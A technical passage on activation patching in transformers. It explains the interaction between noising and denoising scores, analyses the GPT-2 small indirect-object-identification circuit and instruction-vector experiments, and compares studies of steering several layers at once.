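Noising and denoising often give the same component different scores. The gap measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this gap the interaction (INT) and calculate it from four runs of the model.

### Four runs of the model

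Let *a* be the clean prompt and *a′* the corrupted one. M is the component under test, M(a) is its output on the clean prompt, and Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The four runs are:

- Y(a), the clean run with nothing altered
- Y(a′), the corrupted run with nothing altered
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with the component's corrupted output patched in (noising)
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with the component's clean output patched in (denoising)

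The natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE) are then

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both measure what happens when the component alone switches from its corrupted to its clean output. For the NIE, the rest of the model starts from the clean prompt. For the PIE, it starts from the corrupted one. Subtracting the PIE from the NIE gives

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

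so NIE = PIE + INT. This is plain algebra and holds for any model. A positive INT means that the component does more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a negative INT means that it does less.

For example, let Y = m + b + 2mb, where m is the component's output and b stands for everything else. Both m and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Run | m | b | Y |
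|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, the NIE is 4 − 1 = 3, and INT is 2, which is the contribution of the term 2mb. Switching everything except the component, from Y(a′) to Y(a, M(a′)), raises the output by 1, which causal statisticians call the pure direct effect. The total effect of 4 is therefore the sum of the PIE (1), the pure direct effect (1) and INT (2). The component's measured effect includes the whole product term in a noising sweep and none of it in a denoising sweep. There is no arithmetic reason to prefer either sweep, since the product needs both factors.

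The formula for INT comes from epidemiology. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same expression under the name "mediated interaction", which is one part of Tyler VanderWeele's four-way scheme. The names of the other effects have changed. Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect (NIE) in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) and defined it with the rest of the system held at its baseline, so Pearl's NIE is what interpretability researchers now call the PIE. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difference in naming and keep the newer names because they distinguish the two directions of patching.

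### The route around a patched component

Interaction requires some information to get past the patched component, and the residual stream makes this possible for every head and MLP in every layer. Patching a head replaces only what that head adds to the stream. The incoming stream and the other heads in the layer still carry information from the run's original prompt, and together they form the head's bypass. An MLP also has a bypass, because the model adds the MLP's output to the same stream the MLP read.

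Patching the hidden states of all tokens at one layer would block the bypass and make INT 0. But this patch scores 1 at every layer, so it cannot be used to locate the component.

### When the interaction is small

Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB the change in the bypass. In the four runs, the residual stream just after the component is the corrupted value alone, or that value plus δM, δB, or both. These four values are the corners of a parallelogram. The PIE is the rise in Y along one side, and the NIE is the rise along the opposite side.

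If Y is an affine function of the stream, meaning a linear function plus a constant, both sides rise by the same amount and INT is 0. If Y curves, they can differ. For functions smooth enough to have continuous second derivatives, which include the usual transformer operations, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δM · H · δB

|INT| ≤ |δM| × |δB| × K

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y, averaged over the parallelogram, and K is the largest curvature on it. In the toy example, the second derivative that links m and b is 2 and both changes are 1, so INT is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

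INT involves the product of the two changes, so it shrinks faster than the effect itself as the prompts become more alike. If the clean values in the toy example are 0.1 instead of 1, the PIE falls tenfold to 0.1 and INT falls a hundredfold to 0.02, so the NIE of 0.12 is now close to the PIE. K is hard to measure in a real model, so the bound is more useful for showing how INT scales than for predicting its size.

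INT is exactly 0 if the component has the same output on both prompts, if the bypass does not change, or if the effects of the two changes are additive, as they are for an affine function.

To check the scaling, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six attention heads in GPT-2 small and moved each head's output gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The magnitude of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when the curvature is roughly constant along the path. INT became more negative for some heads and more positive for others.

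### Consequences for the choice of prompts

The more the clean and corrupted prompts differ, the more a ranking of components can depend on the direction of patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in several small models by NIE and by PIE. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Correlation |
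|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word goes from singular to plural | 0.99 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The profession changes | 0.826 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | The first year ends in 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The IOI rows are the best evidence because they differ only in the corruption, while the other rows differ in task and sometimes in model. A rank correlation over all heads weights heads that hardly matter as much as important ones, so a low value alone does not show that the rankings disagree about the important heads. The head-by-head results below show that the rankings do disagree about these heads on IOI.

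Using similar prompts keeps INT low, but it hides some components. When only the names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so a sweep cannot find the heads that detect repetition. None of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit then ranks in the top 26 by NIE, although one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a hypothesised circuit. Exploring with small changes, however, misses whatever the two prompts have in common.

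The scaling result also affects benchmarks. Tracr is a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers test their methods on such models because the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT is very small in these compiled programs. The models are piecewise affine, meaning they consist of flat pieces joined at creases. INT is 0 when all four runs fall on the same piece, but it can be nonzero when a crease lies between them, as happens with the piecewise affine function max(x1, x2) from the redundancy example. A method that does well on these programs has mostly been tested on cases where noising and denoising agree, so its score is weak evidence of how well it works on an ordinary language model.

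### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The IOI circuit is well suited to studying interaction because Wang and colleagues worked out each head's role by hand before anyone had calculated INT. They identified 26 heads, in seven groups, that the model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
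- Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- Negative name mover heads write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence.
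- Backup name mover heads copy the name when the regular name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they knocked out a whole group. To check that they had not overlooked any name movers, they knocked out all three at once, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the altered model and chose the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to the repeated name.

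### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated all three quantities for every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. They patched in values from a corrupted prompt instead of the averages that Wang and colleagues used, because those averages do not correspond to any input and calculating the PIE requires a corrupted run. The table shows some of the heads, with ranks out of 144. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

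| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
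| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. L9H6 is one of the three heads that copy the answer, yet corrupting it makes the model do better, so a noising sweep ranks it third from last. Name movers and the backup heads that resemble them have a negative INT, which means they add less when the rest of the model is working normally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern backup compensation.

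The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads show the reverse. Their PIE is small, mostly close to 0, and nearly all of their effect is INT. One reason is that neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, and restoring the signal about which name to avoid cannot help much. These heads are context-specific because their output matters only when other parts of the circuit have the right input.

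The two negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. They hurt performance in both states, but somewhat less in the clean run.

Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. Ranking by NIE moves the four backup heads that resemble name movers from places 4–12 down to places 15–128. Ranking by PIE keeps only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while ranking by NIE keeps all nine. A researcher who used only one ranking would get a plausible circuit with no sign that a group of heads was missing.

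These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the mean. A head's label therefore describes what it does on average and may not hold for a given sentence.

### Interaction between particular components

A head's INT covers its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole. To find out *which* other components are responsible, researchers have to patch them together. The cross-interaction (xINT) of two components A and B is their joint effect minus their separate effects:

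xINT(A, B) = NIE(A and B together) − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

xINT is also the amount by which either component's NIE changes when the other is removed. In the toy examples from the previous section, the redundant pair had separate effects of 0 and a joint effect of 1, so its xINT is +1. The conjunction's separate and joint effects were all 1, so its xINT is −1.

In GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, ablating only MLP 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating only MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so xINT is +0.216. The positive value suggests that the two MLPs partly do the same job. Earlier work had described the early MLPs largely as a chain in which each depends on those before it. A chain would make xINT negative, as it is for four of the six pairs among MLPs 0 to 3.

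In the IOI circuit, xINT corrects some conclusions one might draw from INT. A negative INT suggests that a head is redundant with the name movers, and if so, its NIE should grow when all three name movers are missing. But for three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, the NIE changes by no more than 0.02, perhaps because Wang and colleagues picked heads with a large direct effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect had grown. L10H2 has an INT close to 0, yet its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 normally hurts performance, with an NIE of −0.36, but helps by 0.24 when the name movers are missing.

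The largest response that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report comes from the negative name mover L10H7, not from a backup head. Its NIE goes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are missing, a change of about 1.5 logits. Much of what looks like backup in this circuit may therefore be this head losing its negative effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. Instead of deleting a component, they moved its output in steps from its clean value (a dose of +1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to its value on the opposite prompt (−1). At each step they measured how much a unit further up contributed to the answer. If the unit were a dormant backup, its contribution should stay flat and then rise at some threshold. They found an approximately straight line:

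contribution = constant + slope × dose

Units with a negative slope are "counterweights", which oppose the earlier component in the unaltered model and oppose it less as its signal weakens. In four models that judged whether statements were true or false, 68 of 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

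The slope is closely related to xINT because both measure how one unit's contribution changes with the state of another. They differ because Ahmad and colleagues also recalculated the value they patched into the later unit at every dose. The lines predicted intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, but those doses lay between points already used for the fit, so another smooth curve might have predicted them equally well. Three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the line, so it remains possible that some backups do switch on.

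In the IOI circuit, xINT is also negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This would be expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the other heads detect, because removing either head in a pair would then make the other less useful.

Every pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover has a positive xINT. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, corrupting a negative name mover improves performance only half as much, so about half of the harm that head does depends on L8H6. The context-specific heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, so per-head scores cannot distinguish these two relationships. The AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain the gap between noising and denoising fit only the relationship with the detecting heads.

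### Larger sets and the score for a whole circuit

Three components can have an interaction that no pair among them shows. To get the xINT of a set of three, take the joint effect and subtract the three separate effects and the three pairwise cross-interactions. The same rule extends to sets of any size, so for a set C

NIE(C) = sum of the separate NIEs + sum of xINT over every subset of two or more

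When each separate NIE is split into PIE + INT, the total has three parts: the components' effects on their own, each component's interaction with the unpatched model, and the components' interactions with one another. Single-component tests can measure only the first two. For a circuit of 26 heads, the third part has more than 67 million terms.

Two groups of heads have only one cross-interaction between them, however, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this to explain an odd result. Patching the 26 circuit heads with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching only the heads *outside* the circuit lowered it by 1.44. One would expect patching all 144 heads to do at least as much damage as patching the 26, but it lowered the logit difference by only about 3.68. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52:

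4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68 (with rounding)

With the circuit intact, the outside heads increase the logit difference by 1.44. Without it, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them improves the logit difference by 2.52 − 1.44 = 1.08. Patching all heads did less damage than patching the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain this result.

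Interactions between components affect faithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit's quality. Researchers calculate it by knocking out everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a loss of 0.46. The loss of 1.44 above comes from a similar test that used values from another prompt instead of averages, so the result depends heavily on what replaces the missing heads. Faithfulness also varies with the order of the names, so "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John" give different scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace most of that difference to cross-interactions. Measuring faithfulness involves patching many heads at once, so the score includes all of their interactions and researchers cannot predict it from single-head scores.

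### Why report the interaction instead of removing it

INT makes scores depend on the state of the rest of the model, but removing it loses information. In the results above, ranking by PIE removes INT and misses the heads that detect repetition. Using nearly identical prompts makes INT small and hides the same kind of head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT as a finding in its own right, following the example of epidemiology.

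*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives examples in which a mediator acts only through its interaction with the exposure. Acid reflux inflames the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In the paper's simplified account, the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it causes disease only while the reflux continues. The pure indirect effect (PIE) of the inflammation is therefore 0, and its whole effect is the interaction term (INT). Strong radiation, by contrast, can cause infertility through damage that remains after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect.

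The third example is clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group turns female, but she can't have offspring unless some males remain. Her PIE is therefore 0, even though she plays a part in reproduction. The induction head L5H5 is similar, with a PIE of 0.020 and an INT of 1.062.

Measuring INT takes little compute. Each head needs two patched runs instead of one, and all heads share two unaltered runs, so a sweep of GPT-2 small needs 290 runs per prompt pair. A large INT means that the head's score depends on the prompts and on the direction of patching. A small INT is weaker evidence, because interactions with different components can cancel out, as they may for L10H2.

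INT cannot reveal a completely dormant backup either, like the one in the preemption toy, because δM is 0 and so are the NIE, PIE and INT. Measuring INT therefore does not replace testing combinations of components, and a partial search of those combinations can easily miss something. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model after removing various subsets of heads from both. The two behaved alike when the subsets were random or were whole groups, but a greedy search for the largest mismatch found subsets where they differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

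If some of the circuit is already known, the search can take less computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the known heads and ranks every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. The change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the removed heads, so the interactions don't have to be calculated individually. With the three name movers removed, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the unaltered model. The figure was 40% after removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not just responding to damage in general.

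That test treats the eight backup heads listed by Wang and colleagues as the right answer, but the list may be incomplete. After removing the name movers, the researchers held the eight listed backups at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same with the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90 instead. Some of the compensation evidently comes from heads that are not on the list.

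*Slaying the Hydra* does not need a known starting set. Its method, JuntaLearner, draws random sets of heads, patches all the heads in a set at once, and gradually favours heads that appear in sets with large effects. The sets start large and shrink during training. The method can also pin later heads to their clean values so that they cannot compensate. The paper illustrates the problem with the IOI circuit, where noising scores the backup group at 0.74 and the name movers at only 0.14. Averaging over many sets and pinned heads reverses the order, with the backup group at 0.60 and the name movers at 1.16.

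The practical gain was small in tests on three models and five tasks. On scales where higher is better, JuntaLearner with one setting per model averaged 0.65 for necessity and 0.59 for faithfulness, while ranking heads by plain NIE gave 0.64 and 0.59. Tuning JuntaLearner for each task and measure raised its averages to 0.67 and 0.61. Pinning all eligible later heads lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising of every head. A noising sweep with well-chosen prompts is therefore hard to improve on for finding the heads that matter most. Interactions between heads matter more for explaining what those heads do and for predicting the effect of changing several at once.

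## Intervening on several layers at once

Cross-interaction (xINT), the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, can be computed for whole layers in the same way as for heads. Models have fewer layers than heads, so testing every pair of layers is feasible. Testing windows of neighbouring layers takes the least compute. Testing all pairs takes more, and for larger groups, the researcher has to choose in advance which layers to combine.

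### Windows, pairs and groups

A window is a run of neighbouring layers that the researcher patches at the same time. Meng and colleagues used windows in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to trace how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They disrupted the answer by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". Then they restored the clean outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at one token, moved the window up and repeated the test. Restoring the MLPs helped most in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

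A 32-layer model has only 23 windows of ten layers, so testing them all takes no more compute than an ordinary sweep. However, the results are less detailed. One important layer raises the score of every window that contains it, so a broad peak could come from a single layer or from ten layers that each have a small effect. Narrower windows help to distinguish these cases. If a single layer is responsible, the score hardly falls as the window shrinks around it. Windows also miss pairs of layers that are too far apart to fit in one window.

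Testing every pair of layers finds those. L layers make L(L − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 layers make 120 pairs and 32 make 496. Each pair adds only one patched run per prompt, because all pairs share the unaltered runs and the single-layer runs. Testing all pairs of 16 layers therefore takes 138 runs per prompt: two unaltered, 16 with one layer patched and 120 with two.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical beyond pairs, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 triples and more than four billion possible sets of layers. Reasonable groups to try are the lower, middle and upper thirds of the network, layers whose pairs had a large xINT, or layers that contain a known circuit. As with single layers, it is worth patching the group alone and then everything except the group.

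### How many prompts a joint test needs

Testing many pairs of layers produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 120 pairs would give about six significant results even if no two layers interacted, and 496 pairs would give about 25. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 120 pairs it accepts only p-values below about 0.0004. Researchers can also use half of the prompts to pick a few promising pairs, then test only those pairs on the other half.

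Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. When the patches restore clean values, the cross-interaction of layers i and j is

xINT = Y(both) − Y(i only) − Y(j only) + Y(neither)

where each Y is an average over prompts. An ordinary effect is the difference between only two averages. If all the averages have independent errors of the same size, xINT has twice the variance of a simple difference, so it needs twice as many prompts for the same precision. An interaction half as large as a single effect needs eight times as many prompts to stand out equally clearly. Using the same prompts in all four runs helps, because the researcher can then calculate xINT for each prompt before averaging, and differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

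### Where a model keeps an instruction

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested every pair of layers to find out whether a model stores an instruction before it processes the query. Their prompts consist of an instruction, such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color", followed by a query, here the name of an animal. They ran the model on the whole prompt and saved the hidden states at the instruction's last token, which was always a punctuation mark. They then ran the model on the query with only a filler token in front of it, and copied the saved hidden state onto the filler at one or two layers. If the model then favours the answer the instruction called for, the copied states carried the instruction.

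The models were OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters (16 layers) and 7 billion (32 layers). Each came in a base version and two further-trained versions, one using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, and one using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Four of the eight tasks formed two pairs with shared queries: giving the comparative or the antonym of an adjective, and giving an animal's colour or saying whether it can fly. The other four came from the BIG-bench collection and dealt with metaphors, implied answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

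The main measure was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 divided by its position when all tokens are ranked by logit. Bigoulaeva and colleagues preferred it to the plain logit because copying in a large vector can raise the logits of all tokens together. On the question of whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked best in the SFT version of the small model, raising the reciprocal rank by 0.05. In the base version, patching layers 4 and 8 worked best, raising it by 0.17. Patching those layers one at a time had a much smaller effect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the stored states instruction vectors and conclude that they are superadditive.

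They also had a chatbot rephrase each instruction 200 times and trained a linear probe to identify each rephrasing's task from the hidden states. Its accuracy was above 98% for every task, so the tasks are linearly separable. That alone is not very surprising, since rephrasings of one instruction tend to share distinctive words such as "antonym" or "fly".

Patching 100 prompts for one task took about 4 hours on the small model and 24 hours on the larger one, on high-end graphics processors. The 24 hours covered 32 single layers and 496 pairs, for a total of 528 configurations. At the same rate, all 4,960 triples would take more than nine days per task.

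### Is the joint effect really larger than the sum?

Both patches in this study go to the same token, so the higher patch overwrites the lower one, which then survives only through what the query tokens have already read from the filler. This changes the meaning of xINT. Suppose the query tokens simply add up what they gain from reading the filler at each depth. Let A be the gain from reading it between the two patched layers, and B the gain from reading the intact instruction state above the higher one. When only the lower layer is patched, the copied state carries on upwards through the filler, and reading it above the higher layer contributes D. Then

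lower patch alone = A + D

higher patch alone = B

both patches = A + B

xINT = (A + B) − (A + D) − B = −D

If the carried-up state is nearly as good as the intact one, D is close to B. The joint effect then falls short of the sum, because the sum counts the upper layers twice. The joint effect exceeds the sum only if D is negative, meaning the carried-up state does harm that the higher patch removes. This could easily happen, since a state that has passed through several layers without the rest of the instruction may have drifted. The pair would then look superadditive even though the two layers don't interact. A cleaner design would add a run that patches the lower layer and then restores the filler's own state at the higher layer. That run measures A directly, so the researcher could compare the joint effect with A + B.

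The published logit results for the BIG-bench tasks fit this account. The table shows cases for which the paper lists each single effect and the joint effect.

| Model and task | Layers | Lower alone | Higher alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, implied answers | 0, 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.91 | 1.02 |
| 7B base, implied answers | 1, 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1B SFT, implied answers | 13, 14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
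| 1B SFT, counting objects | 13, 14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 1B SFT, sarcasm | 13, 14 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1B DPO, sarcasm | 13, 14 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In every row, patching both layers has about the same effect as patching the lower one alone. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects only in the two sarcasm rows, where patching the higher layer alone does slight harm. All the layers patched together are neighbours, which leaves little room for drift, so the table does not rule out a real interaction between layers further apart.

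The logit results for the adjective and animal tasks are harder to use. A patch on the filler at the top layer cannot change the answer, because there is no later layer to carry the change to other tokens. Its effect is 0 in the BIG-bench results, but in the base 1B model's results for flying animals it lowers the logit by 0.74. Most likely, the unpatched run differed from the patched ones in some other way, which would add a constant to every effect. The joint effect contains that constant once and the sum of the separate effects contains it twice, so a negative constant makes any pair look superadditive. For antonyms in the same model, patching layer 3 changed the logit by −5.42, layer 5 by −6.17 and both by −6.29. The joint effect is far above the sum of −11.59, but this is not evidence that the layers work together.

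Reciprocal rank is a non-linear function of the logits, so two patches can look like a strong conjunction on this metric even when their logit effects are additive. Suppose five tokens are each 1.5 logits ahead of the right answer, which puts it in sixth place. Two patches each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and together they add exactly 2. Either patch alone leaves the answer sixth, so its effect on reciprocal rank is 0. Both together put the answer first and raise the reciprocal rank from 1/6 to 1.

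The same measure can also hide or reverse a joint effect. In the DPO version of the small model, patching layer 0 raised the reciprocal rank on antonyms by 0.10 and patching layer 3 raised it by 0.11, but patching both raised it by only 0.07. So the effects of these vectors are not always superadditive, even on the measure Bigoulaeva and colleagues preferred. For the tasks with shared queries, they could have used the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the other instruction. This difference stays the same when a patch raises all logits equally, and it varies continuously, whereas rank changes in steps.

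The significance tests do not settle the question. For each task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues took the ten configurations with the largest average effect on rank and checked, for each of 100 prompts, whether the joint effect was at least as large as the sum. A t-test on these yes-or-no results gave p-values close to zero. But the t-values are around −1,000 or even further below zero, which is what one gets by comparing a share between 0 and 1 with 50 instead of 0.5. For layers 3 and 7 in the SFT model, the published t-value corresponds to a share of 0.39:

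(0.39 − 50) / 0.049 ≈ −1,012

The tests therefore show only that each share is below 50, which must be true of every share. The inequality held on 39 of the 100 prompts for this pair, and on about half of them in the DPO model. Many of the other tested pairs include the top layer. Patching that layer has no effect, so the joint effect equals the effect of patching the other layer alone, and the inequality holds automatically. Testing the ten largest effects on the same prompts used to select them also favours pairs whose effects were large by chance.

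An effect on a minority of prompts can still make the average superadditive, and it probably does for flying animals. In the base 1B model, intervening on layers 4 and 8 together raised reciprocal rank by 0.17. No single layer was among the ten best configurations, the weakest of which gained 0.05, so the separate effects of layers 4 and 8 add up to at most about 0.1. This is decent evidence of a superadditive effect on reciprocal rank for one task. It is still unclear whether the effect would remain on the logit scale or after separating out the carried-up state.

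### From instruction vectors to circuit selectors

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then asked what the rest of the model does with an instruction vector. They argue that scoring components one at a time would give misleading results here, so they traced paths through the unaltered model.

For a given input, they replace each MLP with a matrix that produces the same output on that input. If the activation function sets negative values to zero, this means keeping the active neurons and dropping the others. They treat the rescaling steps the same way. Every step is now linear, so the model's output is a sum over paths, each leading from one input token through particular heads and layers to the end of the prompt. There are far too many paths to examine them all, so they follow each head only to the token it attends to most. They then multiply the matrices along each path and keep the paths that would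 on their own put the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

Few paths pass this filter, on the order of a thousand or fewer per token. The most common starting point is usually the last token of the instruction. The exception is the two-sentence instruction about flying, where most high-ranking paths start at the full stop after the first sentence. The substance of the instruction is already complete at that point, since the second sentence is only a request to print "yes" or "no". This supports the idea that the model processes an instruction as soon as it can.

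The heads along these paths were nearly the same for different tasks in layers 0 to 3 and diverged in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that a shared set of early heads builds the instruction vector, which then determines which later heads carry out the task. They therefore call instruction vectors "circuit selectors".

The evidence doesn't fully support the name. The filter keeps paths that favour the right answer, and the right answer differs between tasks, so the filter could pick out different late heads even if all the heads behaved alike. The matrices are also valid only close to the input they came from. They hold each attention pattern and each set of active neurons fixed, but an instruction vector would have to change these to select a circuit. Swapping the vector and checking whether the later heads respond would be a direct test.

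Their broader conclusion, that graphs of components are unreliable when effects are superadditive, is also too strong. Superadditivity rules out giving each component a fixed score and adding the scores, but a causal graph can still represent it, for example with a node that multiplies its two inputs.

### Steering one layer or several

Steering studies test whether changing several layers shifts a model's behaviour more than changing one. A larger shift is plausible because later layers can cancel a vector added at a single layer. However, none of the studies below compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, so a gain from extra layers is not evidence of superadditivity.

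The clearest advantage of intervening on several layers appears in a system that makes a language model tutor in a chosen style. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors for seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or asking students to explain a step. They added the vectors to Qwen3.5-9B at 12 layers (every second layer from 6 to 28) and had another model judge whether each reply made the intended move. For comparison, they steered only layer 20, with a vector scaled up to match the total size of the 12 changes. Steering 12 layers worked better for all seven moves (p < 0.001 for each, corrected for multiple tests).

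Layer 20 may have been a poor choice for the comparison, though. Fawzi and colleagues chose it because earlier work on Qwen models had found it effective. But removing layers 6 to 12 from their own vectors reduced success on six of the seven moves, while removing layers 22 to 28 reduced it on none. Vectors trained only for layers 6 to 12 worked nearly as well as the full set on several moves. Using a single layer in that range might have narrowed the gap.

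In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about physics. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Starting from ten directions related to physics, they found similar ones in other layers and weakened them, either at one layer or at every layer up to that one. Weakening them at every layer up to the chosen one scored better on a combined measure of topic avoidance and coherence, and was less sensitive to the strength of the change. The test used one topic and one opening sentence. When they strengthened a topic instead, steering many layers usually made the model write more about it but could make the text less coherent.

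The best number of layers to steer also depends on how the vectors are made. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained a small network to predict the best layer to steer for each input, then compared steering that layer alone with steering the two or three it ranked highest. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best when the vectors averaged the difference between wanted and unwanted answers over many examples, while one layer worked best when a second network produced a vector for each input. Extra layers helped more consistently when the models wrote free text.

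Their results also suggest why steering several layers might help even if the layers do not interact. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steering each input at its best layer would have increased the models' response by 55% and 86%, respectively. Adding vectors at several layers makes it more likely that at least one is near the best layer for a given input.

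*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compares single-layer and multi-layer versions of the averaged-difference method. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, steering several layers lowered the toxicity score more than steering one layer did, by 0.070 against 0.022 in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.114 against 0.090 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The multi-layer version did slightly worse at suppressing anger in Gemma, at 0.041 against 0.046.

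Saadatinia and colleagues' own method steers several layers along sparse-autoencoder directions that point the same way from layer to layer. In Gemma, it was the only method they tested that reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, while keeping the text fluent. In Llama, however, restricting the method to one layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full version, and harmed fluency less. These results contradict their claim that only the full version meaningfully reduced sycophancy on this task while preserving fluency.

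Spreading *different* goals over different layers seems to achieve little. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stress one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice, without stressing the others. They scored each method by how often it raised the chosen value minus how often it raised the other three. Giving each value its own layer scored 1.5 percentage points, while using a single layer for all four scored 5.9. Correcting for the overlap between the four directions at that single layer raised the score to 14.0.

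### Controls for a joint test

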